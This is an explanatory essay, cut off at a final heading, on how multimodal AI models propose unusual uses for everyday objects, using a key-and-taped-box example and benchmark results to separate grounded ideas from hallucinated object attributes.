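# Creativity and hallucination when AI models propose unusual uses for everyday objects

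## What do creativity, affordance and hallucination mean here?

Multimodal models are AI models that take in images as well as text and answer in text. People use them for help with practical problems. For example, someone without the right tool for a small job might send a photograph of a shelf and ask how to do the job with the objects on it. A good answer often involves repurposing, which means using an object for something other than its intended function. These requests are a useful test because a model can easily suggest an unusual use, but it is hard to suggest one that works, since that depends on the particular object in the picture.

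Suppose someone photographs a taped cardboard box with a door key beside it and no knife or scissors in sight, then asks a model how to open the box. The model might suggest drawing the key's serrated edge along the tape. This example comes from *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, in which Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) test models on repurposing everyday objects and call the ability they are looking for "evidence-seeking creativity". If the model instead recommended the small blade that folds out of the key's head, it would be describing a part that the key in the photograph doesn't have. Both answers use the same object for the same job, and both read well. Someone who had not seen the photograph might prefer the second, since a blade cuts tape better than a key's teeth.

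### How a model can describe a key without checking it

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) summarise the standard design in *Mirage Probes*. It joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a learned projection converts these into the form in which the language model takes in words. In the models they studied, the converted patches go in before the user's question. The language model then writes its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Its training text included many sentences about keys, so it can describe a key convincingly from those alone. The design does not ensure that the phrase "small folding blade" is based on the patches that show the key.

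In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about pictures in 20 categories without attaching any pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. For most models, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent when the questions came with extra instructions that testers commonly add. The models invented details such as car number plates and expiry dates, and their descriptions looked no different from those they wrote about real pictures. The wording of an answer is therefore poor evidence that the model used the image.

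Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect two separate causes. Sometimes a model may base its answer on the wording of the question and on what is usually true. At other times it may form something like a false internal picture and answer from that. They leave causal tests of this hypothesis to later work.

### Creativity: originality and usefulness

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is both original and effective, where "effective" can mean useful, fitting or valuable. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced the history of this definition in a 2012 article, "The Standard Definition of Creativity", which is now the usual reference for it.

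An idea needs both parts, and a scoring rule can easily lose sight of that. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, point out that if a scorer simply adds originality to usefulness, an aeroplane made of cinderblocks does well on originality alone. They multiply instead:

C = U^α × O^β, with α + β = 1

Here C is creativity, U is utility and O is originality. U and O range from 0 to 1, and their exponents are weights that determine how much each counts. With equal weights, the score is the square root of U times O, so an idea that rates 0.5 on both scores 0.5. An idea with an originality of 0.9 and a utility of 0 scores 0, whatever the weights. The folding blade is an idea of this second kind. It cannot cut tape because it does not exist, but a rater can only find this out by looking at the key.

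Runco would not call either answer fully creative. In a review of *The Hard Problems of AI*, Runco (2025) argues that human creativity involves intention and honest self-expression, and that AI output is at most "artificial creativity". Kim and Runco include this view in a longer version of their formula by adding a term for intentionality. The term is zero for anything AI made alone, which makes the whole score zero. This is a real dispute about the process behind an idea, but a person who wants the box open can still apply the two-part test to the idea itself.

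The best-known test of this kind of thinking is the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for as many uses as possible for a common object such as a brick. The psychologist J. P. Guilford developed it with Paul Christensen and others around 1960. The test measures divergent production, a wide search for many answers to an open question. Guilford distinguished this from convergent production, a narrow search for the one right answer, as Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*.

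*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) lists what scorers measure. Fluency is the number of responses, flexibility is the number of different categories they fall into, and originality is their statistical rarity. Some scorers also measure elaboration, the amount of detail. Fluency and originality tend to rise together, so a long list scores well partly because of its length. The test is also a modest guide to creativity more broadly. A meta-analysis that the paper cites found an average correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking and creativity-related measures.

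Usefulness is missing from that list, and some versions of the instructions explicitly allow impractical answers. This omission matters more when a program scores the answers. A common method places each answer in a numerical space where texts with similar meanings are close together, then measures its distance from a reference point, such as the answers people usually give. Suppose most people suggest opening letters or scratching lottery tickets with a key. "Cutting parcel tape" is close to those answers, while "boiling it down for soup" is far from them and scores higher. The calculation compares only words and doesn't include the key's hardness, size or edge. Impossible ideas are also rare partly because people discard them before writing anything down, so a scorer who rewards only rarity favors them.

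The remedy is to check separately whether a proposed use would work. Kim and Runco describe a scoring system for open-ended mathematics tasks in which a solver first tests whether an answer breaks any constraints. An answer that does gets a utility of zero. The system scores originality independently, by comparing the answer with earlier ones. No solver exists for keys and tape, so someone or something has to examine the object. When Haase and colleagues gave the Alternative Uses Test to a range of widely used language models in early 2025, all of them did better on average than the average person. Those scores don't show how many of the uses would have worked.

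### Affordances and functional fixedness

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word affordance for the actions an environment makes possible for an agent. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) uses it in this sense, as "action-possibilities". An affordance depends on the agent as well as the object, so a low wall affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. In repurposing, the relevant affordances often belong to one part of an object. A key, for example, may cut tape with its teeth but not with its round head.

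Affordances follow from attributes, which are the properties of a part. Gjerde and colleagues give the example of driving in a nail without a hammer. The solver has to work out which of a hammer's properties are needed to drive a nail (weight, solidity, a flat face), then find them in another object, such as a saucepan. Qian and colleagues divide attributes into physical ones, such as shape, material and sharpness, and attributes of state, such as whether a part is clean, intact or within reach. Either kind can determine whether an object suits a task. In another of Gjerde and colleagues' tasks, a beach towel stands in for oven mittens. A soaking wet towel would be a bad choice because water carries heat to the hand quickly, even though the towel has the same fabric and thickness as when dry.

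People often miss affordances that are in plain view. The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker studied this with the candle problem, in which people must fix a candle to a wall or door using the things on a table, including tacks and a small box. The solution is to tack the box up and stand the candle on it. People find this solution much less often when the box is full of tacks than when it is empty, because they see a full box only as a container. Duncker called this habit of seeing only an object's usual use "functional fixedness".

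Language models could fall into something similar for a different reason, since they learn from text in which objects appear alongside the things they are usually used with. Gjerde and colleagues designed their task around this. Each question offers one suitable object that has little to do with the missing tool and two unsuitable ones that people associate with it. In the hot cake question, the unsuitable objects are a saucepan lid and a chef's hat. The task builds on an earlier experiment by Yiu and colleagues, who asked for a way to draw a circle without a compass. The suitable object was a round-bottomed teapot, while the ruler was unsuitable but associated with the compass.

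A solver can also make the opposite mistake, functional fixedness, which here means overlooking the key's teeth. A model that avoids this by claiming the key has a blade makes a different mistake, because it invents a part the key doesn't have.

### Hallucination

In medicine, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. The term is looser in AI. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to false content that a model produces when answering a question, often with no sign that the content is made up.

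*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has shifted. Machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. By 2023 it was standard to separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which a reader cannot verify from it. As language models spread, many authors began to use the word for any fluent falsehood about the world. Jiang and colleagues' 2024 survey reflects that stage, with one class for conflicts with real-world facts and another for departures from the user's instructions or the context.

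Liu and colleagues' own definition of hallucination makes the standard of truth explicit. Whoever judges an output must first name a reference world, such as a document, a database or a physical scene, and say which part of it the model had access to and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. The judge then splits the output into separate claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. In their notation, an output y to an input x contains a hallucination if at least one claim c in it has T(x, c) = false, where T is the function that assigns the marks.

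With the real key as the reference world, "the key has a serrated edge" is true and "the key has a folding blade" is false, so the second answer is a hallucination. "The key is brass under its plating" might be unknown. The definition also excludes bad planning, such as when a model describes the key correctly but suggests rubbing the tape with the key's smooth head.

Definitions differ on how to treat unknown claims. Suppose a photograph shows one side of a key, and a model says there is a blade on the hidden side. If the reference world is the photograph, that claim is unknown, and under Liu and colleagues' rule it is not a hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses a wider definition that includes information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable". The wider definition seems better for repurposing, because a person who relies on the blade cannot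 do the task if it is missing, whichever definition applies. An ungrounded hallucination, in this sense, is an asserted attribute, part or affordance that the available evidence does not support. An idea is grounded when it rests on properties that were observed, stated in the task, or soundly inferred from these.

Liu and colleagues insist that a judge should not remove the hedges from a claim when deciding whether it is an assertion. "The key may have a blade on the other side, so turn it over" is a conjecture rather than an assertion, and it prompts the user to look.

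For models that take in images, researchers commonly sort hallucinations into three kinds, which *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) sets out:

- **An absent object.** The model mentions something that is not in the image, such as a pair of scissors beside the box.
- **A wrong attribute.** The object is there, but the model gets its size, shape, colour, material or number wrong. *GLSim* (2025) has the example of a "red car" that is blue. A smooth-edged key that the model calls serrated would be another.
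- **A wrong relation.** The model misplaces objects relative to each other, as with *GLSim*'s cat, which is under the table and not on it. A key that hangs out of reach, in an answer that has it lying next to the box, would mislead in the same way.

Papers classify hallucinations differently. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts a wrong number or position as an attribute error. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) groups both with errors about the object itself, so rates of "attribute hallucination" from different papers may not be comparable. The folding blade is hard to classify under any of these schemes, because the blade isn't there but the model describes it as part of an object that is.

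Wrong attributes deserve the most attention here because whether a part can cut, pad or hold water depends on its shape, material and state. They are also easy to miss. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) observes that a model that makes such an error has still named the right object, so a check on objects alone will not catch the error.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these errors come from habits of language, as many researchers had assumed. They asked three small open models yes-or-no questions about colour, material and state, and analysed 10,791 cases in which the correct answer was no. They asked each question twice, once with the photograph and once with a plain grey image, and measured how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" each time. The lean with the grey image reflects the words alone, and it barely helped to predict the errors: a classifier that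 used it was right about 59 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. The lean with the photograph predicted the errors far better, but this result is less informative because the direction of that lean is the model's answer. With a picture present, language habit alone explains few of these mistakes, though for colour words it had some bearing on which ones the models got wrong most often.

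When judging material, the small models gave wrong "yes" answers for rubber in 44.4 per cent of cases and for paper in 41.9 per cent, and removing doubtful labels changed neither rate. For steel, removing them cut the rate from 45.5 to 4.5 per cent, because most of the objects counted as errors were visibly metal and had been labelled wrongly. An idea that needs a part to be rubber, to grip a shelf or protect a wall, would therefore depend on a judgement these models often got wrong.

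## What separates a grounded unusual use from an invented one?

An unusual use can fail because the object lacks a property the idea needs, or because it has the property but the property doesn't do the job. Qian and colleagues treat both failures as hallucination when they define evidence-seeking creativity. Novelty, in their definition, comes from "recombining observed object properties with task goals", while validity depends on inspecting the relevant part and on physical plausibility. A model may start by guessing that a key's teeth would cut through tape, or that a piece of rubber would stop a hook from denting paint, as long as it then checks the guess against the picture and the limits of the task.

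The definition therefore covers how a model reaches an idea as well as the idea itself. Two models could give the same advice about the key, one after examining its edge and the other from general knowledge of keys, but only the first would be seeking evidence.

Qian and colleagues describe three ways a proposal can go wrong. A model may invent an attribute, for instance by calling a key's worn, rounded teeth sharp. It may assume a part it hasn't seen, such as the folding blade. Or it may propose a plausible function that the object's shape, material, state or accessibility rules out, such as cutting with the key's smooth round head or with a key that lies inside the taped box. They point out that such a mistake could lead a robot to act unsafely.

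### Objects, parts, attributes and affordances

To say exactly where a proposal went wrong, it helps to have a standard way of writing one down. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, a companion paper that tests models on text descriptions of household objects, use four levels. They divide each object *e* into parts P(e), list the attributes A(p) of each part *p*, and derive from these the affordances F(p):

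e → P(e) → A(p) → F(p)

The parts have to cover the whole object without overlapping, and each has to be a unit that could be useful on its own. The attributes include the part's present state, so two objects with the same name can have different uses. For example, a dry, empty vacuum-cleaner bag can store things, while a dry, full one is dense and compressible and could serve as a temporary cushion. A model given only the information that there is a vacuum bag in the room can't determine which use is available.

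An affordance in this scheme is an action together with three conditions:

f = (a, C_u, C_e, C_r)

Here *a* is the action. C_u is the use condition, meaning any preparation the object needs. C_e is the environment condition, such as a light source for focusing light through glass. C_r is the recipient condition, which limits what the part can act on.

The worked example is the glass lens of a pair of spectacles. It normally focuses light, but a person could also cut with it. The use condition is that the lens must first be broken, and there is no environment condition. The recipient, or the object being cut, must be thin to medium in thickness, fairly soft and no harder than glass, such as tape or paper. The entry also lists ways the idea could fail, such as fragments too small to grip or a user who can't handle sharp glass safely.

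Qian and colleagues grade unusual uses from 1 (a last resort) to 5 (something people would readily do). The broken lens gets a 2. Uses at every grade must be based on the part's listed attributes, so a strange use can be as well grounded as an ordinary one.

GPT-5.2 wrote these entries under an instruction not to add attributes missing from the part's description. This leaves room for novelty in the last arrow of the chain, which connects attributes to an action. The first two arrows describe the object, so a model that makes something up there is describing a different object. A key isn't designed to open parcels, for example, but its edge may still have the attributes needed to open one.

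The lens example also shows that the rule allows attributes that are soundly inferred as well as those that are observed. One of the attributes listed for cutting is a sharp edge, which an intact lens doesn't have, but the entry is reasonable because glass is fragile and breaks into sharp pieces. A model may also propose to create an attribute, which is what the use condition is for. "File the key's teeth until they are sharper" suggests a change to the key, whereas "the key's teeth are razor-sharp" is a claim about the key in the photograph.

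In this notation, the key's action is to tear the tape along the seam of the box. The use condition is a grip on the key's head that leaves the teeth exposed. The environment condition is a surface that keeps the box steady. The recipient condition is thin tape, preferably stretched across a gap between two flaps.

In the multimodal paper, Qian and colleagues attribute the key's usefulness to a thin, rigid, serrated edge, while *CreativityBench* attributes it to a rigid, sharp tip. Both explanations are plausible, but they need different checks, since a key with good teeth and a blunt tip would support only the first. Knowing that an object is a key isn't enough to confirm either feature.

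The written structure is limited in what it can establish. In *CreativityBench*, a claim about an object is correct if it agrees with the entry GPT-5.2 wrote for that object. Human reviewers approved about 95 per cent of a small sample of entries, so the entries are a fairly good stand-in for facts. Someone with a photograph of a real key has no such entry and has to find the key's attributes by looking.

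### Testing a proposal claim by claim

The test below combines this structure with Liu and colleagues' method of splitting an output into separate claims. Neither group sets out the test in this form.

1. Split the proposal into claims about the part, its attributes, the conditions, and the way these lead to the goal.
2. Mark each claim. It is *observed* if the picture shows it or the task states it. It is *inferred* if it follows from observed facts and reliable general knowledge. It is *conjectured* if the proposal offers it as something to check. It is *invented* if the proposal asserts it without any of this support.
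3. Cross out the invented claims and ask whether the rest still lead to the goal.
4. Before acting, check any conjecture that the conclusion depends on.

For the earlier photograph of the taped box and the door key, a grounded answer might tell the user to hold the key by its head and drag the toothed edge along the tape where the flaps meet. It might add that the metal is stiff enough to tear thin plastic tape, but that the user should try a corner first because some tape contains reinforcing threads. A fabricated answer might tell the user to unfold the small blade from the key's head and make a shallow cut along the seam, because the blade is sharp.

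| Answer | Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The key has a thin, toothed edge | Observed | The photograph shows it |
| Grounded | The key is rigid | Inferred | It looks like metal, and a soft key could not turn a lock |
| Grounded | A thin, rigid, toothed edge tears plastic tape | Inferred | The teeth press on a small area |
| Grounded | The tape may contain threads | Conjectured | The user is to try a corner first |
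| Fabricated | The key's head holds a folding blade | Invented | The photograph shows a solid head |
| Fabricated | The blade is sharp | Invented | There is no blade |
| Fabricated | A sharp blade cuts tape | Inferred | It is true of blades in general |
| Fabricated | Tape runs along the seam | Observed | The photograph shows it |

The grounded answer contains no invented claims. Its originality comes entirely from the third row, which links the key's edge to a job that keys don't normally do. Two of the fabricated answer's four claims are invented, and the other two don't give the user a way to cut the tape on the box. Counting the errors would not show that the answer's conclusion depends on the invented claims, which is what matters.

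A false detail doesn't always undermine the proposed use. Suppose the grounded answer also described the key as hardened steel. The photograph can't establish that, and many house keys are brass. The toothed edge would tear the tape either way, so the use still works. If the key is brass, the answer contains a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, even though the idea is sound. It is therefore worth judging the detail and the idea separately. The false detail could still cause trouble later if the user believed it and bent the key trying to lever open a paint tin.

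The hardest claims to mark are those on the border between inferred and invented. Most door keys have cut teeth, so it is fair to expect teeth on a key in someone's pocket, but not to describe them on a key whose edge is plainly smooth in the photograph. Some novelty keys contain a small blade, so it isn't enough that an attribute is possible for objects of that type. A reasonable standard is that the attribute should hold for nearly all similar objects and that nothing in the picture should count against it. Careful people could still disagree about a particular claim, and they should ask for more support when being wrong would do more harm.

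Whoever applies the test also needs access to the object. In *CreativityBench*, Qian and colleagues turned a similar test into instructions for a model. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 100 problems from MacGyver, an earlier collection of everyday problems that call for unconventional solutions. In one condition the model simply proposed a solution, and in the other it had to list the tools, divide them into parts, infer their physical properties, work out what those properties make possible and check each step against the constraints. GPT-5.2 scored the results out of five. The longer procedure raised the average score for physical grounding from 3.44 to 3.54 and for feasibility from 3.44 to 3.52.

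When Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison with generated pictures of the scenes, the longer procedure again improved correctness only slightly. One explanation is that the model wrote the list of properties itself. If it mistakenly lists a blade as part of the key, every later step will be consistent with that mistake.

### Fabrication, misjudgement and lucky guesses

A proposal can describe an object accurately and still fail. In one of the multimodal paper's tasks, the user wants to trim wrapping paper without a ruler and keep the paper from slipping. Qian and colleagues report that two small open models, before any special training, focused on the rubber grip of a pen. The pen does have a rubber grip, which could stop the paper from slipping at one point, but it can't guide a long, straight cut. The error is a misjudgement of how the attribute serves the goal, not a fabrication.

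The two mistakes need different remedies. A closer look at the key is enough to show that it has no folding blade. Looking at the pen again won't help someone who already sees it correctly but misunderstands what trimming paper requires. That person needs to understand the mechanics better or do a quick test on scrap paper.

Qian and colleagues' discussion of hallucination includes functions that an object can't support, but their error analysis separates these from invented features. It uses the code "hallucinated affordance" when the model assumes a feature or capability that doesn't exist. Another code covers mismatches, where the part's real shape, material or mechanics are wrong for the task. A separate code covers parts that are suitable in principle but inadequate in practice, for example because they are too small or too unstable. The narrower use of "hallucinated" is more helpful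 because it points to the right remedy.

The word "capability" makes the boundary less clear. Suppose a model suggests cutting the tape with the key's round head. If its explanation is that the head has a sharp rim, the model has fabricated an attribute. If the explanation is that the head is smooth but firm pressure will be enough, the physics is wrong. If there is no explanation, the suggested use is still an ungrounded hallucination because nothing supports it.

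The evidence that judges can tell these cases apart is encouraging but limited. Qian and colleagues labelled 50 failures by hand, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them on the main cause of 92 per cent of the failures. However, their instructions to GPT-5.4 called for a picture of the correct object but not of the one the tested model had chosen. To assess the chosen part, GPT-5.4 relied on the tested model's answer and a written note about why the correct part was better.

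In *CreativityBench*, Qian and colleagues compared three models as judges. The main category that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose matched GPT-5 Mini's in about 91 per cent of cases and Qwen3-32B's in about 83 per cent. Each judge was instructed to work from a single sentence explaining why the proposal was inferior. This agreement shows that the models interpret explanations similarly, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice for themselves that a proposal had invented a blade.

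Lucky guesses are harder to detect, because every claim in the answer is true. A model might mention the key's serrated edge only because most keys have one. In an interactive version of *CreativityBench*, models could read an object's description only by requesting it. When GPT-5.2 chose both the right object and the right part, it had requested that object's description only 29.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B.

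Qian and colleagues' multimodal benchmark, which offers close-up pictures on request, produced a similar contrast. When GPT-5.4 Mini named the right part, it had looked at the close-up only 27.9 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-VL-32B had always looked. The correct answers GPT-5.4 Mini gave without looking were not all pure luck, because it had already seen a picture of the whole scene and could infer a good deal about an object's likely parts from its name alone.

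Evidence-seeking creativity requires the model to check the object as well as give the right answer. Someone comparing a lucky answer with the photograph would mark all of its claims as observed, but they could test whether the model had checked by changing the object. If they swap the key for one with a smooth, round barrel and the model still recommends dragging its teeth along the tape, the original answer probably didn't depend on the picture either. That answer would have worked for the user with the toothed key, but it would fail a user with the smooth one.

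### Older accounts of disciplined imagination

The idea of inventing freely and then checking is much older than multimodal models. In *Creative Cognition*, Finke, Smith and Ward (1992) gave psychologists an influential version called the Geneplore model, from "generate" and "explore". People first produce rough ideas, often without knowing what they are good for. They then explore the ideas' uses and limitations, and may return to generate more. Faced with the taped box, a person might first think of a key, a pen and the corner of a bank card, then consider what each could do to the tape.

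Under the model, a wild first idea does no harm because it isn't yet a claim about anything. A person or an AI model can consider many such ideas and discard most of them. Problems arise when the answer presents an idea as fact without putting it through the second phase.

However, a person can do much of the exploring in Geneplore in their head. In Ronald Finke's experiments on mental imagery, participants imagined combining simple parts, such as a hook, a cone and a sphere, into a useful object. They couldn't change most of the shapes but could choose the sizes and materials, which makes sense for an object that hasn't been built yet. A person repurposing a key has to accept its existing metal and teeth, so the exploring must include looking at the key.

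A closely related problem in philosophy is how the same mental power can let people escape the world as it is and also inform them about it. Kind and Kung (2016) call this "the puzzle of imaginative use" in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on imagination and knowledge. Kind (2016), in *Imagining Under Constraints*, answers that people can learn from what they imagine when they constrain it by facts about the world.

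Kind's account places two constraints on imagination. The reality constraint requires a person to imagine the relevant things as they are. The change constraint requires them, when they imagine something being different, to follow the consequences that the change would really have. Imagining the key with a folding blade breaks the reality constraint, because the imagined key differs from the real one from the start. A person who pictures the smooth head slicing through tape imagines the key correctly but breaks the change constraint, because real tape wouldn't part that way. The distinction between fabrication and misjudgement therefore applies to human imagination as well as to AI.

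Jones and Schoonen, in *Embodied Constraints on Imagination*, add that the imaginer can't have too much control over the constraints. People can choose to imagine travelling instantly from Amsterdam to Leeds, but they can't learn from that whether they can visit a friend this weekend. This may explain why the self-written lists of properties helped GPT-4.1 mini so little. When the model writes its own constraints, it can get them wrong in its own favour. A close-up photograph of the key is a better constraint because its contents don't depend on what the model expects.

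Stuart (2020), in *Productive Anarchy of Scientific Imagination*, argues that the constraints philosophers propose rule out either too much or too little. Rules for repurposing objects could fail in both ways. A ban on attributes that aren't visible would exclude the broken lens, whose sharp edge doesn't exist yet, while a rule that allowed anything physically possible would let in the folding blade.

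Stuart's argument concerns scientific imagination, where a useful idea may have to contradict what everyone currently believes. Household repurposing is an easier case because someone can usually inspect the object. The claim-by-claim test also avoids some of the difficulty because it lets a model make a claim but limits what that claim can support. A model can suggest that the key might have a blade on its hidden side, but it can't base advice on that blade until someone has looked. This doesn't fully answer Stuart, since no list of constraints can replace people's judgment about which inferences are sound.

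### Is everything a model writes a hallucination?

One could object that the distinction between grounded and invented uses is pointless. A language model produces true and false sentences in the same way, by continuing text with likely words, so perhaps all of its output is hallucination. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a version of this argument in a widely shared 2023 post. He wrote that hallucinating is in a sense all these models do, and that people use the word only when the result is false.

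The description of how language models generate text is broadly fair, but it would not distinguish grounded reasoning from ungrounded reasoning, because one model can produce both about the same objects. To build their training data, Qian and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write two responses at the same point in a task. One was guided by the object's recorded attributes, and the other followed instructions to misread the evidence and assume hidden properties. Both had to be fluent and follow the same format.

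But the conclusion doesn't follow, because "hallucination" here describes the relation between a claim and the evidence for it. The photograph supports "the key has a serrated edge" and contradicts "the key has a folding blade", whatever process produced the two sentences. Humans also use imagination for both fantasy and planning, which is the starting point of Kind and Kung's puzzle, and nobody concludes that every plan is a fantasy. Even if imagination and hallucination turn out to share a mechanism inside a model, a user would still need to know which claim about the key to act on.

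The objection is still useful because a fluent description of a key is poor evidence about the key. How the model works matters when someone is deciding whether to trust its next answer without checking it. They then need to know whether the model's descriptions change when the object changes.

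## How does the distinction apply to real household objects?

The taped box is an easy case because the key's toothed edge is visible and the user can try it on a corner of the tape. Other household jobs depend on properties that are harder to judge, such as whether a soft material will stay in place or whether a bag is full, and some depend on properties a photograph can't show at all.

The first three cases below come from Qian and colleagues' multimodal benchmark. Each model was given a picture of a room and the names of the objects in it. On each turn it could inspect an object, inspect one of the object's parts, or answer. Inspecting a part returned a close-up and a short text description. An answer was correct if it named the same object and part as the gold answer, which the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers published responses that two small open models, versions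 of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, gave before and after being trained to check objects more carefully. The researchers picked these cases to show what the training changed, so they are not a fair sample of how the models behave.

### Protecting a wall from a hook

A user wants to stop a small metal hand-towel hook from denting the paint on a bathroom wall. The reference answer is a rubber pad from the end of a tension shower-curtain rod, the kind that a spring holds in place between two walls.

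The untrained 8-billion-parameter model inspected a microfibre hand towel, read that its surface was very plush, and suggested putting a small piece of it between the hook and the wall. The towel is soft, and a fold of it would probably give the paint some protection. Qian and colleagues object that a towel may bunch up, flatten or slip out, whereas a small rubber pad would stay at the point of contact and spread the force. The description also listed the towel as slightly wet, and the model didn't mention this drawback of placing it against paint.

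The deciding claim in this case is that the curtain rod is rigid, which the model assumed without inspecting it. The tube is rigid but the pads on its ends are soft, so the model overlooked the useful part by treating a claim true of most of the rod as true of all of it. Under the claim-by-claim test, the model had observed that the towel is soft but had no support for the claim that nothing on the rod is soft.

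The trained model inspected the same towel, but it kept inspecting objects and eventually reached the pads. Their description listed soft, stretchable, high-friction EPDM, a synthetic rubber. Those properties support the advice to put a pad where the hook touches the wall.

However, the trained model's answer also included the claim that the pads were specifically designed for cushioning, when their main purpose is to grip the wall. It included no warning that the rod might slip without one of its pads. The description contained the words "exact diameter in mm" but no number, so the model had no way to determine whether a pad would fit behind the hook. The idea is well grounded, but a careful answer would have included instructions to take the rod down first and check the fit.

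### Finding a straight edge for wrapping paper

In the wrapping-paper task, the user has neither a ruler nor a cutting mat, so they need something long and straight to mark along and something flat to work on. Both untrained models misjudged what a pen's rubber grip could do. The smaller model kept going back to the grip and to parts of a mask until it ran out of its 50 turns, even though it got the same description of the grip each time.

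The gold answer is the lid panel of a fabric storage bin that fits under a bed. The trained 8-billion-parameter model inspected the bin on its first turn and answered on its third. According to the description, the panel is laminated fabric with a sheet of plastic inside, semi-rigid and very sturdy, with a smooth, wipe-clean finish. The answer depends on the panel being large, flat and stiff enough to support a sheet of paper. The description supports the stiffness, and the pictures give a reasonable idea of the shape and size.

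The model's final instructions are weaker than its choice of part. They describe the lid as "non-slip", with a smooth surface that will keep the paper from shifting. The description doesn't support this, and a smooth finish is a reason to expect the paper to slide. The invented property matters because the user had asked how to stop the paper from slipping.

Qian and colleagues credit the trained model with using the lid as both a backing surface and an alignment guide. The model's earlier reasoning mentioned a straight edge, but the instructions printed in the paper only tell the user to lay the paper on the lid and mark it with the pen, without explaining how to get a straight line. The benchmark still counted the answer as fully correct because it scores the object and the part, not the explanation. A more useful answer would have told the user to weigh the paper down and check that the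 lid's edge was straight before marking along it.

### Clearing an overflow slot

Damp hair and soap have blocked the overflow slot of a bathroom sink, and the user wants to loosen them enough to rinse out. The room contains an electric beard trimmer and a double-edged safety razor, among other things. The gold answer is the trimmer's guard comb, the plastic attachment that controls how short it cuts. This case is harder because the trimmer has both a good part and a bad one, so the model must choose the right part as well as the right object.

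The untrained 8-billion-parameter model chose the trimmer's blade head. The smaller model considered the blade head too, then settled on the razor blade because it was sharp, rigid and good for scraping. The razor blade might well dislodge some of the hair, but its sharpness adds little because the blockage is soft. A bare blade in a narrow slot could also cut the user or scratch the sink.

The razor answer also contains a fabrication. The description listed the blade as partly visible, blocked and slightly hot. The model inferred that the blade was unobstructed and safe to use because it was partly visible and slightly hot. But the blade was blocked, and warmth is no evidence of safety. The answer fails mainly because it has the user put a razor blade into a sink, which would still be a problem if someone corrected the fabrication and freed the blade.

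The trained 4-billion-parameter model also inspected the razor blade, but then moved on to the guard comb and chose it. The comb was visible and free, and its fine teeth could rake through soft hair with much less risk. Its description was incomplete, with entries such as "specific plastic type" and "springiness/elasticity" that named a property without giving its value. The model filled the gaps by calling the plastic durable and springy. Some flex is a reasonable guess for a plastic comb, but the model also falsely claimed that the comb was specifically designed for such tasks.

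The idea's success depends mostly on whether the comb's teeth fit into the slot, not on any of those details. The model had no measurements for the teeth or the slot, but the user could check the fit in a few seconds by holding the comb against the opening.

### Real properties that models overrate

Each rejected answer starts from a real property of the object. The towel is soft, the pen's grip resists slipping and the razor blade is sharp. The main mistake in these answers is treating that property as enough for the job. A search for made-up properties would catch the claim that the blade was unobstructed, but it would miss the errors with the towel and the pen.

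Larger counts suggest that mismatches between a part's real shape, material or mechanics and the job are common. When Qian and colleagues sorted the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's errors by main cause, these mismatches made up just over two-thirds of the physical errors (31.2 of 45.3 percentage points). Qian and colleagues' *CreativityBench* again found mismatch to be the most common specific cause of failure, although invented features were also frequent.

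The same thing happens when models choose tools for their normal purposes. *Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could pick the right tools from pictures of places such as workshops and kitchens. In 42 to 61 per cent of the errors, the model replaced the correct tool with a similar one visible in the scene. Checking whether each named object was present would not have caught these errors.

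### An empty vacuum bag and a full one

*CreativityBench* includes a vacuum-cleaner bag that can store things when empty and cushion them when full, so whether a proposed use works depends on the bag's current state. Suppose someone is packing a lamp, and their photograph shows a vacuum bag on the floor. The suggestion "Put the bag under the lamp as padding" depends on the claim that the bag is full, since an empty one would flatten. If the person instead wanted somewhere to keep spare cables, the bag would need to be empty.

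A photograph can provide some evidence of whether the bag is full, since a bulging bag probably is and a flat one probably isn't. But a stiff bag may hold its shape when empty, and a photograph won't show a bag that is still inside the vacuum cleaner. The user can check by lifting or squeezing the bag. They should also make sure the opening is closed, or dust will leak onto the lamp.

Qian and colleagues class mass as a physical attribute and fullness as an attribute of state, but the two aren't independent. Filling a vacuum bag changes its weight and how it responds to pressure. A model therefore has to recall the bag's physical properties and then work out how being full changes them.

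Damage can also rule out an obvious choice. *PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included tasks in which the usual tool for the job was in the picture but broken, such as a plunger with a crack in it. The correct response was that no suitable tool was available. GPT-5 was right on 36.75 per cent of these tasks, compared with 93.97 per cent for the best of five human participants. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models associate tools with jobs without properly understanding what makes the tools work. The scores alone don't show whether a model missed the damage or saw it and failed to realise that it mattered.

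### Properties that a photograph can't settle

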